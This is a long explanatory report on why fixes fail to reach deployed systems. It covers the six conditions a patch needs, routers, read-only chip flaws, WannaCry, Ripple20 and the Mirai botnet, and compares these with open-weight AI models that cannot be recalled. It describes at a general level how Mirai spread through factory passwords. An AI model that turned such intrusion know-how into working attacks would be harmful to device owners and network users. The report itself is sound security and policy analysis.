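# Deployed systems that cannot be patched: from embedded devices to open-weight AI models

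## What has to be true for a patch to work?

Software almost always ships with unnoticed mistakes. A mistake is a vulnerability when an outsider can use it to make a system do something its owner does not want. The usual remedy is a patch, a change the maker issues to remove a fault from a system already in use. Most people know patches as the "updates" on their phone or laptop. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards institute NIST, that only a patch or a newer version removes a vulnerability completely without also removing some function. A firewall leaves the fault in place, and switching off the faulty feature means the owner can no longer use it.

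Firmware, the software stored in a device that makes its hardware work, also has faults that need patching. Much of it runs in embedded devices such as routers, cameras, infusion pumps and factory controllers, which each have a computer built in for one job. Every maker eventually stops issuing security fixes for a product, on a date called the product's end of support, but the product may stay in use for years afterward.

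Relying on patches is a choice about how to build things. In *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm*, a chapter from a 2018 book, the security writer Bruce Schneier contrasts it with how engineers build aircraft, buildings and medicines, which they test at length beforehand because the consequences of mistakes are so serious. Software companies mostly ship imperfect products and repair the faults as people find them, a practice called patch-based security. *Patching is Not Security*, from CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, argues that needing a patch is already a failure and that engineers should build things that do not need one. Schneier thinks engineers lack the skill to get security right the first time, so they have no choice but to patch quickly. If he is right, the safety of an imperfect product depends on whether the patch arrives.

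AI models raise the same problem in a newer form. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users reach the model over the network. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, publication makes AI more transparent, lets many more people test models for weaknesses and reduces market concentration. A fault in a model is usually an unwanted behaviour, with no single wrong line to correct as there might be in an ordinary program. For example, a safeguard, meaning any measure meant to stop the model from helping with harm, may fail when a user words a request cleverly.

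### Six conditions

Schneier describes the repair process in three steps: whoever discovers a vulnerability tells the vendor and the public, the vendor issues a patch, and users install it. That description takes for granted several things that usually hold on a laptop and often fail elsewhere. In full, the chain has six conditions:

1. Someone finds the fault.
2. Someone is still responsible for fixing it.
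3. The faulty part is one that people can change.
4. A channel reaches each copy.
5. The person who holds the copy installs the fix.
6. The old version goes out of use.

A break anywhere leaves the fault in place on at least some copies, however well the other conditions hold.

Companies, academics and independent researchers look for faults, and some firms pay for reports. Criminals look too, and some government agencies keep what they find for their own use. Discovering a fault also creates risk when the other steps toward a patch are weak. Souppaya and Scarfone note that risk usually rises once a vulnerability becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to build tools for it. If nobody will repair the product, publication gives attackers a lasting advantage, and CERIAS treats this as a reason to keep some vulnerabilities quiet unless attackers are known to be using them. Schneier's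 account of the early 1990s supports publication. Researchers reported faults to vendors privately, and the vendors mostly did nothing, sometimes for years, until researchers began to publish the details. Secrecy may protect the owners of products that nobody can fix, but it also reduces the pressure on vendors to fix their other products.

That pressure works only if a vendor still accepts the job of patching. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It defines an unsupported device as one whose manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or issues patches for it. Outsiders may still find faults in such a device, but nobody will act on their reports. Vendors who do accept the job can still be slow. Schneier cites a 2016 survey in which about 20% of vulnerabilities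 had no patch on the day of disclosure, and only a further 1% got one within a month.

The third condition fails most clearly for code in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. Even careful design can't eliminate such code. *CWE-1310*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of design weaknesses, warns that some of the code that starts the hardware and checks whether a patch is genuine can never be patched. Other systems are hard to patch because of the procedures involved. Schneier reports that changing one line of code on an aircraft can cost more than a million dollars and take a year, because the altered product has to be certified again.

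A finished patch then has to reach the systems that need it. Tesla sends updates to its cars overnight. In 2015, Chrysler had to fix 1.4 million vehicles by mailing each owner a USB drive to plug into the dashboard. People with pirated software often get no updates. Anyone may repair open-source code, but CERIAS points out that many systems running it have no connection to an official source of patches, so the repairs never reach them.

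Recent figures on patch installation are poor. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations and looked at vulnerabilities that CISA lists as already exploited by attackers. CyberScoop reported that the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, while the median time to a complete patch rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predates the surge in attackers' use of AI to find vulnerabilities, so that surge does not explain the decline.

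Organisations may delay a patch because they need to test it or wait for a scheduled outage, and because patches sometimes break things. In 2017 a flawed patch left some owners of Lockstate's internet-connected locks unable to lock or unlock their doors. Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations to allow a grace period and then force installation, for example by keeping unpatched machines off the network. Forcing installation works only where somebody has authority over the machine.

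A patch also has to stay installed. Restoring a backup may bring back the old version, and resetting a device may return it to a vulnerable factory state, so Souppaya and Scarfone suggest that organisations keep checking after installation. The risk is small for most phone owners but large when old copies are easy to keep and someone has a reason to prefer them.

### Where the chain breaks

The table puts five systems through the six conditions and gives the first one that fails.

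| System | First condition that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Current phone | None, if the owner installs updates; otherwise 5 | The maker writes fixes and sends them to the phone |
| Router past end of support | 2 | The maker no longer looks for faults or issues patches |
| Chip with a fault in read-only memory | 3 | Nobody can rewrite the code after manufacture |
| Hosted model | None, once someone finds the fault | The provider runs the model and can change it centrally |
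| Downloaded model | 4 | The developer has no channel to copies on other people's computers |

Phones are a best case for patching. Schneier attributes the relative security of phones and computers to full-time teams of engineers who write patches, and to the money that pays for them. Even so, by his account, in 2018 handset makers often passed on Google's Android patches months late, and about half of all Android phones had gone more than a year without one.

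The chain applies to a fault rather than to a whole product, since one product can contain faults of several kinds. A phone can receive every update its maker sends and still contain a chip with a permanent flaw. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) describes such a flaw in the start-up code of the iPhone XS through the iPhone 11 series. According to Gangwar's *Your aging iPhone might be vulnerable to a flaw Apple can't patch* (2026), the only way to avoid it is to move to a phone with a newer processor.

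Hosting a model removes most of the ways a repair can fail. Souppaya and Scarfone describe the equivalent for ordinary software, where a customer stops running a program and uses it over the network instead, leaving the vendor to patch it. The provider of a hosted model is responsible for the repair and also holds the copy that needs it, so conditions 2 to 6 are all the provider's responsibility. The customer has nothing to install and no old version to return to. A successful repair still depends on someone noticing the fault, the provider choosing to act, and the correction working as the provider hoped.

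Publishing the weights separates those roles again. The developer of a downloaded model may still be in business and willing to fix it, and weights are easy to change, so conditions 2 and 3 can both hold. But the copies are on computers that the developer does not control and often does not know about. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* observes that copies spread quickly after release. The UK AI Security Institute judges that a developer can slow the spread by halting downloads but cannot roll the release back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise treats it as a basic property of open-weight release that a model cannot be recalled, meaning taken out of use everywhere rather than only withdrawn from distribution.

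If a developer built an update channel, such as a download tool that checked for corrected versions, it would meet the fourth condition but not the fifth or sixth. The owner of an old router would presumably accept a security fix that installed itself. But someone who downloaded a model to misuse it would not want the fix, because the fault is what makes the model useful to them, and they can keep the old files indefinitely.

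### Unpatched, unsupported and unpatchable

A system is unpatched when a fix exists but the holder has not installed it. It is unsupported when nobody makes fixes for it any more. It is unpatchable when no one could apply or impose a fix, however much they spent.

The WannaCry attacks of May 2017 show why it matters whether a system is unpatched, unsupported or unpatchable. WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, and it struck computers around the world, including some in England's National Health Service. Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw in March for every version of Windows it still supported, according to Engadget's *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight 'WannaCrypt' attacks (updated)* (2017), so any infected machines running those versions were unpatched. Most Windows XP computers had been unsupported since 2014. On the day of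 the attacks, Microsoft released a fix for XP and two other old versions to everybody, which its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls a "highly unusual step". After that, an XP machine without the fix was unpatched against this flaw, but it had never been unpatchable.

Schneier nevertheless calls XP "unpatchable" in his account of the same outbreak. *The Internet of Things Is Wildly Insecure—And Often Unpatchable* (Schneier, 2014) had already used both "unpatched" and "unpatchable" for embedded devices. Official documents also use the term loosely. Souppaya and Scarfone's category of "unpatchable assets" includes end-of-life products, products with no means of updating, and machines that must run without interruption because something critical depends on them. MITRE's *CWE-1329* gives the example of storage devices that are "end-of-support" and therefore "cannot be patched".

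This looseness matters little to someone running a network, whose immediate task is to isolate or otherwise protect any machine that has no fix today, whatever the reason. It matters more when the question is who could fix the problem. Dealing with an unpatched system is mainly the holder's responsibility. An unsupported system may get a fix if the maker changes its mind, as Microsoft did, or if a law requires one. Code in read-only memory can't be changed, whatever anyone pays or the law requires, so the only options are to replace the system or protect it from outside. The rest of this report keeps the three words' meanings separate.

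Schneier mentions Amnesia, a botnet (a group of infected devices that one operator controls) built on a vulnerability in digital video recorders. The vulnerability had been public, and fixed in the design, for a year, but the recorders already in people's homes had no way to receive the fix.

Whether a downloaded model can be patched depends on whether one means a single copy or all of them. If the developer publishes a corrected version, any holder who wants it can switch, so a copy that hasn't yet been replaced is unpatched rather than unpatchable. The published model as a whole is unpatchable because nobody can force every holder to switch. The unchanged copies will include those of anyone who wanted the faulty behaviour.

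## Why do fixes fail to reach old and embedded devices?

*The Internet of Things Is Wildly Insecure* (Schneier, 2014) describes how three companies usually share the work of making a home router. A firm such as Broadcom or Qualcomm makes the chip and supplies basic software for it, typically a version of the free Linux operating system with some other components. A second company, whose name often doesn't appear on the product, chooses a chip based on price and features and builds the router around it. The company whose brand is on the box may add a user interface and a few features. Profit margins on the chips are slim, and all three companies do little engineering before the router ships.

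Once the router is on sale, the chip maker turns to its next chip and the assembler to products that will use it, and neither makes maintaining the old ones a priority. The brand deals with the customer, but it often has no source code (the readable form of a program that engineers work from) for parts of the firmware. Skilled programmers can alter machine code directly, but the work is slow, and a company selling cheap routers has little reason to pay for it. Schneier overstates the problem when he says that nobody can patch a component that comes only as machine code.

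A router may be out of date on the day someone buys it. Schneier cites a survey of common home routers in which the software components were four to five years older than the device. Every copy of Linux in the survey was at least four years old, and every copy of Samba, a file-sharing program, was at least six. According to Hypponen (2017), then research chief at the Finnish security company F-Secure, some connected devices ship with outdated operating systems, so they may have publicly known vulnerabilities before they are first used.

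A flaw in a chip maker's software also ends up in the products of every company that builds on it. Between September 2025 and August 2026, the traffic that the security vendor Zscaler blocked for its customers included attempts to exploit decade-old flaws in a software development kit from the chip maker Realtek, according to *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026). (IoT, the Internet of Things, means everyday objects with a network connection.) Device assemblers start from such a kit when they write firmware. A correction to the kit reaches a router already in someone's house only after the assembler rebuilds the firmware for that model, the brand publishes it and the owner installs it.

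According to Schneier, nobody alerts owners to security updates, and they usually have to find and install the files themselves. Internet providers can sometimes patch a customer's router remotely, but he says this is rare. Often they have to send a new router instead, which can cost them a year's profit from that customer. By the time he wrote, criminals in Brazil had already exploited this neglect to take over 4.5 million home routers and commit financial fraud.

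### Did personal computers have the same problem?

Schneier thought embedded devices in 2014 were in much the same position as personal computers in the mid-1990s, when fixes came slowly and users rarely installed them. Over the next twenty years, publishing vulnerabilities made PC vendors act faster, and automatic updates installed patches for users. He doubted that publishing vulnerabilities would help embedded devices as much, because their makers had less expertise and some flaws could not be patched.

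Schneier's account of computers has held up fairly well. When the WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017, computers that had installed Microsoft's automatic updates were already safe from it. That month, his *Ransomware and the Internet of Things* called patching imperfect but the best system available, and predicted that it would fail for connected household devices.

The evidence since then mostly supports him on embedded devices too. More than a decade after the 2014 essay, routers and cameras accounted for over 93% of the attacks on specific types of device that Zscaler blocked. But this is a vendor's count of attacks on its own customers, and it doesn't measure what share of devices are insecure. It also can't show whether new routers are better than old ones, because new models could have improved a good deal while attackers kept targeting old ones.

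Embedded devices also differ from computers in how long people keep them, which Schneier discussed in the 2017 essay. He put the life of a phone or computer at two to three years, but expected to keep his car for 15 years and his refrigerator for at least 20. When people replace their computers often, insecure models go out of use without anyone having to repair them. But selling a more secure refrigerator today does not fix one that somebody bought ten years ago and still uses.

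In 2014, Schneier expected large internet providers to push for better devices because they paid for the service calls and replacements. By 2017, he argued that the market would not solve the problem and that governments would have to step in.

### Devices that cannot accept a fix

Some products, like the video recorders in the Amnesia botnet, cannot receive updates. Hypponen points out that both the operating system and the program running on it need to be updatable, and that on some devices changing either is difficult or impossible. He partly blames inexperience. Companies that had made only appliances were adding network connections, often to collect data about customers, and had become software companies without hiring people who knew how to secure software.

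An update mechanism also brings risks. Hypponen has seen drones fall out of the sky because an update began during flight. He still recommends automatic updates, as long as the owner can postpone them.

Even a phone that gets regular updates can contain a part that can't be patched. In September 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the start-up code in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which are used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple keeps this code in read-only memory to stop attackers from replacing it, so Apple couldn't correct it either. The danger was limited because an attacker had to connect a cable to the phone, and the effect disappeared when the phone restarted.

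Apple's next chip, the A12, was not vulnerable to checkm8, but owners of affected phones had to buy a newer one to get rid of the flaw. In 2026, researchers disclosed a different permanent flaw in the A12 and A13. Replacing hardware removes a known flaw in read-only memory, but the new chip also contains code that nobody can correct.

### When the maker leaves or keeps control

In a 2017 essay, Schneier describes a hypothetical internet-connected door lock whose maker has gone out of business. If ransomware infects the lock, the owner can either pay the ransom each time it happens or throw the lock away. A law requiring companies to support their products for longer can't help once the maker has closed, because no company is left to write the fix.

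Far more often, the maker is still in business but has moved on to newer products. Zscaler also recorded attacks on decade-old flaws in equipment from D-Link, which still sells routers.

A hospital may be unable to patch a machine because the company that sold it still controls the software. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog on how WannaCry affected the National Health Service (NHS), gives the example of MRI scanners with Windows XP built in. The suppliers generally managed these scanners, and the hospital trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals, could not apply updates themselves. National health bodies told the auditors that the suppliers' support was often poor.

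The emergency fixes that Microsoft released in May 2017 included one for Windows XP Embedded, the edition for built-in computers. But a hospital with a scanner running that edition still needed the supplier to install the fix.

A trust could instead disconnect the scanner from its network, but this could disrupt patient care. Staff at some trusts could not send scan results to clinicians treating patients elsewhere in the hospital. By 19 May, NHS England had identified 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, or 1% of all such equipment. This count excluded machines that staff had disconnected as a precaution.

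Suppliers have some reason to be cautious. A faulty update to a scanner could harm a patient, and changing regulated equipment can require retesting and recertification, as with the aircraft software in Schneier's million-dollar example. Factories that run machines around the clock may have to stop production to install a patch. In both settings the equipment works well enough without the patch, so waiting looks safer until someone attacks it.

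### Components that nobody knew they had

A manufacturer can fix a flaw only if it knows that its product contains the affected software. In June 2020 JSOF, an Israeli security company, announced 19 vulnerabilities, which it called Ripple20, in a small piece of software that devices use to exchange data over a network. Manufacturers had been building the software, made by the American company Treck, into their products for more than twenty years. JSOF estimated that the flaws affected hundreds of millions of devices, including printers, infusion pumps and industrial controllers, from companies such as HP, Intel, Schneider Electric and Rockwell Automation.

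Treck was still in business and wrote a fix, but finding everyone who needed it was hard. Treck knew its own customers, but some of them had put the software into parts sold to other manufacturers, who might never have heard of Treck. Treck had also worked with a Japanese company in the 1990s, and the two later developed and sold separate versions. A hospital with an affected pump had no easy way to find out, since neither the pump nor its manual would normally mention the networking software.

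Ripple20 suggests that publishing a vulnerability doesn't always put pressure on the vendor, because a manufacturer that doesn't know it uses a component has no reason to respond to a warning about it. An attacker can still find vulnerable devices by trying the flaw on every device within reach.

### Which computers did WannaCry infect?

The evidence suggests that the attacks of May 2017 mainly hit computers running Windows 7, one of the versions that Microsoft had fixed in March. Many news reports blamed Windows XP, which seemed an obvious explanation because it was old and long out of support.

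Microsoft released the original fix on 14 March 2017 (*MS17-010*), about two months before the WannaCry attacks began on 12 May. It covered Windows Vista, 7, 8.1 and 10 and the server versions from 2008 onward. The emergency fix in May was for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Server 2003, which Microsoft said were in "custom support". Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry* explains that companies in this scheme pay for patches after a product's retirement. Microsoft said it was making the update for these versions "broadly available", which suggests that the fix already existed and that most XP users lacked it only because they had not paid for custom support.

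Kaspersky found that 98.4% of the WannaCry attacks it detected were on Windows 7. It knew of fewer than a dozen cases on XP, most of them apparently researchers infecting their own machines. The BBC's *Windows 7 hardest hit by WannaCry worm* gave Kaspersky's figure as over 97% and described the cases as infections. According to Computerworld, Kaspersky was counting attacks its software had blocked, so the figure describes which of its customers WannaCry tried to infect. BitSight, which rates other organisations' security, examined 160,000 computers that had been infected. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 67% of them ran Windows 7 without the latest updates.

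The two percentages are far apart and come from different populations, so averaging them would be misleading. Both are higher than Windows 7's share of all Windows computers at the time, which was about 53%. XP's share was about 8%, so if WannaCry had struck each version in proportion to its use, roughly one victim in twelve would have been running XP.

Laboratory tests help to explain why XP largely escaped. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, the security firm whose researcher stopped the outbreak, describes tests that tried to infect several versions of Windows over a network. The worm's attack on a flaw in Windows file sharing did not work reliably on the first try, and the worm stopped after five attempts on a target. It infected Windows 7 after several attempts. It failed to infect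 one edition of XP, and another crashed at random without becoming infected. When the testers ran WannaCry directly on XP, it encrypted the files as usual.

XP had the flaw, but few XP machines were infected because the worm's method of attack worked badly on them. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky thought Microsoft released the emergency fix in case someone adapted the attack to work on XP, which seems a good reason to have released it.

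| Windows version | Free fix before 12 May 2017? | Evidence of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7 | Yes, from March | The majority of cases in both vendors' counts |
| Windows Server 2008 | Yes, from March | Kaspersky saw attacks on it; Kryptos Logic could not reproduce an infection |
| Windows 10 | Yes, from March | Microsoft said the attack did not target it |
| Windows XP | No, only once the attacks had begun | Fewer than a dozen cases known to Kaspersky; crashed or resisted in tests |

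In the NHS, too, most of the infected devices ran unpatched Windows 7. That alone doesn't show that XP was harder to infect, because over 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7 and only about 5% ran XP, so most infections would have been on Windows 7 even if the two were equally vulnerable. The auditors also mention problems with scanners running XP, which seems at odds with the laboratory results. Some of those problems could have been crashes, and others could have come from staff disconnecting scanners as a precaution.

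NHS Digital, the service's technology body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch, so the failure to install it had little to do with ignorance. NHS Digital could not compel trusts to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the WannaCry attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed. The attack disrupted at least 80 trusts, and NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

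Unpatched machines were still common after the WannaCry attack had made headlines around the world. The malware contacted a particular web address before encrypting anything and stopped if it got an answer. A Kryptos Logic researcher registered that address on the first day, which prevented further damage but left the flaw open on every unpatched computer. Over about two weeks, the firm recorded contacts from some 727,000 internet addresses that it judged to be probable victims. One organisation was first infected on 18 May, six days after the outbreak, and by 25 May its machines had contacted the web address nearly 150,000 times. Kryptos Logic suspects that many organisations did not know they were infected, because nothing on their screens had changed.

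Organisations running Windows 7 could have installed a free patch at any point in the two months before the 2017 infections, and doing so would have prevented most of them. Retiring XP would therefore have prevented few. Unsupported machines are still the bigger worry over time, because each new flaw found in them is likely to stay open.

### How much old software is still in use?

Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Windows 11's hardware requirements ruled out millions of working computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction, nears 75% market share*, so many people could not upgrade.

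Estimates of how many users stayed on Windows 10 vary widely. TweakTown's *Windows 11 market share slips, users retreat back to Windows 10* cites StatCounter, a web analytics company, which put Windows 10 at 41.17% of desktop Windows use in October 2025 and about 44.6% in December. By the end of February 2026 the figure was 26.45%, according to TweakTown's *Windows 11 market share sees dramatic increase in 2026* (2026). The share apparently rose after support ended and then fell sharply within two months, which is a reason to be cautious about the individual numbers. TweakTown calls StatCounter's data an approximation and warns that the company may revise it.

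The downward trend is easier to believe. Hale (2026), in *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs*, puts Windows 10's share at 16.9% in July 2026. TechSpot's *One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10* (2026) attributes the one-in-six estimate to Lansweeper, which sells software that organisations use to track their computers, so its data may not represent home users well. In October, WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) reported that Windows 10 had hit a record low in September. Microsoft has said that Windows runs on more than 1.4 billion devices. If Lansweeper's percentage held for all of them, over 200 million would still have been on Windows 10 in July.

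Home users may be slower to move. In January 2026, the security vendor ESET estimated that 21 million computers in German households, or 48%, ran Windows 10, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 10's extended support ends in eight month* (2026). ESET also counted 840,000 running older versions, including Windows 7 and XP.

Some of the Windows 10 machines in these counts were still supported. Microsoft offered an extra year of security updates, due to end on 13 October 2026, to owners who enrolled, and Windows Latest says that enrolling takes less than a minute for anyone already using a Microsoft account. Enrolled computers were still getting fixes in July and others were not, but a count of Windows versions doesn't separate them. Hale reports that the average Windows 10 device had around three times as many known, unfixed vulnerabilities as a Windows 11 device. Some of that gap may come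 from owners who never enrolled, and some from owners who enrolled but installed the updates late.

Nobody has comparable figures for how many old routers and cameras are in use, since most of them don't report to anyone. Attack traffic gives an indirect indication. Mirai, malware that first appeared in 2016, made up 92.9% of the distinct malicious programs that Zscaler observed in attacks on connected devices. The oldest flaw in Zscaler's data was a 13-year-old one in Linksys routers. Its researchers thought the traffic targeting it probably came from attackers scanning for routers that might still be vulnerable, so it doesn't prove that many remain. But scanning takes little effort, and a few vulnerable routers would be enough to make it worthwhile.

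## What did the Mirai botnet show, and why has it lasted?

In 2016, a botnet called Mirai used cameras, video recorders and home routers to disrupt some of the best-defended services on the internet. It carried out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that real users can't get through. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed the outbreak using records from universities and from companies that had defended the targets.

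Makers often ship every unit of a product with the same username and password, and Mirai depended on these remaining unchanged. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted logins through Telnet, an old system for typing commands to a distant computer. When one answered, the infected device tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. If a pair worked, the infected device sent the address and password to a server run by Mirai's operator, and a separate program logged in and installed the malware. The newly infected device then searched for more devices while waiting for orders to attack.

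Both the weakness Mirai exploited and the method it used were already known. BASHLITE, an earlier family of malware, had tried six usernames and 14 passwords, and a botnet called Carna had used factory passwords to take over about 420,000 devices. Mirai had a longer list, including username and password pairs specific to particular cameras and routers, and a faster way of searching for devices.

Mirai's first scan came from a single address at an American hosting company on 1 August 2016 and lasted about two hours. Some 40 minutes after it ended, infected devices began scanning on their own. They numbered 834 in the first minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and nearly 65,000 within 20 hours. The number doubled about every 75 minutes, which is slow for a worm. Blaster, which attacked Windows computers in 2003, doubled every nine minutes. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that Mirai may have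 been slowed by weak hardware, the need to guess logins or a bottleneck in the program that installed it.

### How many devices did it infect?

The researchers counted infections with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact such addresses, so most of the traffic they receive comes from people scanning the internet. Because Mirai chose its targets at random, infected devices contacted these addresses too.

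The researchers used a quirk in Mirai's code to separate it from other scanners. Each request to open a connection includes a 32-bit number, which software normally picks at random. Mirai set this number equal to the address it was contacting. Over seven months, the telescope received 116.2 billion packets with this match, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

Those packets came from 55.4 million addresses but far fewer devices, because internet providers regularly give home connections new addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore counted the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. By that measure, Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 devices for much of September 2016, peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November and fell to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017.

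Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections when the researchers mapped them in September. Identifying the devices was harder, partly because Mirai shut down the services that an outsider could have used to recognise them. The researchers could identify the device's type or maker in only 31.5% of the responses they collected. Most of the devices they identified were routers, security cameras and video recorders.

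### What did Mirai attack?

On 21 September 2016, Mirai sent 623 gigabits of traffic per second to the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. The site had faced 269 DDoS attacks in four years, and this one was 35 times the average size. Akamai, which was defending the site, sampled the addresses involved, and 96.4% of the sample matched devices that the network telescope had recorded scanning for Mirai. Attacks on OVH, a French hosting company, had begun three days earlier.

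If 250,000 devices took part in the attack on Krebs, each had to send only about 2.5 megabits per second on average, which many home connections can support.

The attack on Dyn on 21 October affected far more people. Dyn ran part of the domain name system, which converts a website's name into the numerical address that a browser needs. The attack overloaded Dyn, so many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably after gaming companies and disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident. The same botnet attacked PlayStation, Xbox and other gaming services that day, and the Dyn addresses it hit handled lookups for PlayStation. About 71% of the addresses the attack came from matched Mirai, so other machines may also have taken part.

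Akamai also ran a program that posed as an infected device and listened for the operators' orders. It recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017. Many of the targets were game servers, and others included a Liberian telecoms company and a Russian cooking blog. DDoS-for-hire services, which attack targets chosen by paying customers, have a similar mix of victims.

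### Was Mirai a failure of patching?

Mirai was only partly a patching problem. The original outbreak exploited badly chosen passwords and needed no coding error, since Telnet was supposed to let in anyone with the right password. Where owners could change the password, doing so would have kept Mirai out without a patch, but many of these devices have no screen or keyboard, and their owners may not have known that a remote login existed. Where the password was fixed in the firmware, as news reports in 2016 said of some cameras and recorders, only the maker could change it. A maker could have issued an update that turned Telnet off or required a new password, but Antonakakis and colleagues note that the devices had little infrastructure for applying security patches.

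A later version of Mirai did exploit a software flaw, and that flaw was closed much sooner. On 26 November 2016, infected devices began attacking routers through the system that internet providers use to manage them remotely. The attack caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom (900,000 Germans lost their connection, according to a Krebs headline) and helped push Mirai to its peak. Deutsche Telekom soon patched its customers' routers, which it could update automatically. By 10 December, the European networks that had suddenly ranked among the worst affected had fallen back down the ranking.

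The comparison suggests that bad code does not fully explain Mirai. Deutsche Telekom's routers had the more technical fault, but a company was responsible for them and had a way to reach them. Many of the cameras and recorders needed only a different password, but nobody could change it on all of them.

Restarting a device removed Mirai, which deleted its own file once it was running and so existed only in memory. But the password stayed the same, so the device could be infected again. The telescope's counts average about one Mirai probe per address every 12 minutes over the seven months. An infected device tried ten of the 62 username and password pairs, so a camera that accepted one of them had about a one in six chance of infection at each attempt. By this rough estimate, most such cameras would have caught Mirai again within a few hours of restarting.

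Antonakakis and colleagues recommended giving each device its own random password and blocking remote access by default. They expected attackers to move on to software vulnerabilities, so they also recommended automatic updates, which they thought were possible but difficult to build. A device has to check that an update is genuine, often with very little computing power, and restore the old version if the installation fails.

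Telling owners about a problem is also difficult. No one can tell from outside who owns a camera, and its maker may have no way to contact the owner. The researchers suggested requiring devices to register an email address with the manufacturer. Even then, a warning would help only if the owner had a simple way to act on it.

Updates and warnings lose most of their value once a maker stops writing fixes. Antonakakis and colleagues expected this to leave hundreds of thousands of working devices unprotected, much as Windows XP machines already were. They thought the danger to other internet users would grow until those devices went offline. Owners have little reason to unplug them, because an infected camera usually still works and the damage falls on whoever the botnet attacks.

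### The source code

On 30 September 2016, someone using the name Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on Hack Forums. People who wanted a botnet like Mirai no longer had to write one. They could download the code, change the addresses of the control servers and start infecting devices.

Other operators appeared within weeks. The original botnet had attacked Krebs and OVH, but by mid-October newer ones had overtaken it, and one of these attacked Dyn. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. They could not prove that each group had a different operator, but many of the operators were plainly rivals. Mirai removed competing malware from the devices it infected, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control-server addresses the researchers tracked.

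The new operators also changed the code. Between November 2016 and February 2017, the researchers saw 48 new sets of usernames and passwords. Some versions exploited software flaws, and others were harder for analysts to reverse-engineer. The original code avoided US Department of Defense addresses, but one operator removed that restriction.

These improvements mattered less than one might expect. The botnet that attacked Dyn showed no sign of development in the samples the researchers collected, yet it was the largest by one indirect measure, how often infected devices at a big American internet provider looked up its control servers. Another group kept adding passwords and ranked 19th of 33 by the same measure. The published code worked well enough with almost no changes, so an operator needed little skill.

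Deleting a forum post does not remove the copies that people have already saved, and the same is true of published model weights. Finding the people responsible did not help much either. Krebs named the man he believed to be Mirai's author in January 2017, and police arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack in February, but by then other people had been running their own versions for months. Mirai had shrunk considerably by late February, but the largest falls were concentrated in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia, for example, had lost 98.5% of its infections since September, which suggests that some internet providers had stepped in.

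### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Two botnets that became prominent in 2025, Aisuru and Kimwolf, use the same kinds of device on a larger scale. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) lists routers, cameras, video recorders, firewalls and computers in public clouds among the machines Aisuru infected. It also mentions an allegation that Aisuru's operators tampered with a manufacturer's firmware at its source. If so, some devices may have received the malware from a supplier their owners trusted.

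Cloudflare, which protects websites from DDoS attacks, has published very different estimates of Aisuru's size. The December brief puts it at about 500,000 devices, but *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) puts it at one to four million. Some of the difference may be due to devices changing IP addresses, as it was with Mirai. Early analysis showed that 74% of the addresses used in Aisuru's attacks were active for two days or less.

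Kimwolf is closely related to Aisuru and mainly infects Android TV devices. It can also reach devices that a home router normally shields from the internet, such as digital photo frames, which Mirai's random scanning would have missed. According to Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack*, Kimwolf infected more than two million Android devices and spread through residential proxy networks. These services route customers' traffic through other people's home connections, which can give an attacker a way past the router.

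The record attack attributed to the two botnets reached 31.4 terabits per second (Tbps), about 50 times the traffic that hit Krebs's site, and lasted 35 seconds. Techzine dates it to 19 December 2025, but The Hacker News (2026) and Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* place it in November.

The record attack almost certainly happened in November. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* describes a separate campaign that began on 19 December, "just weeks after" the record attack, and peaked at 24 Tbps. Techzine quotes a Cloudflare statement that combined the two events, which probably explains the later date.

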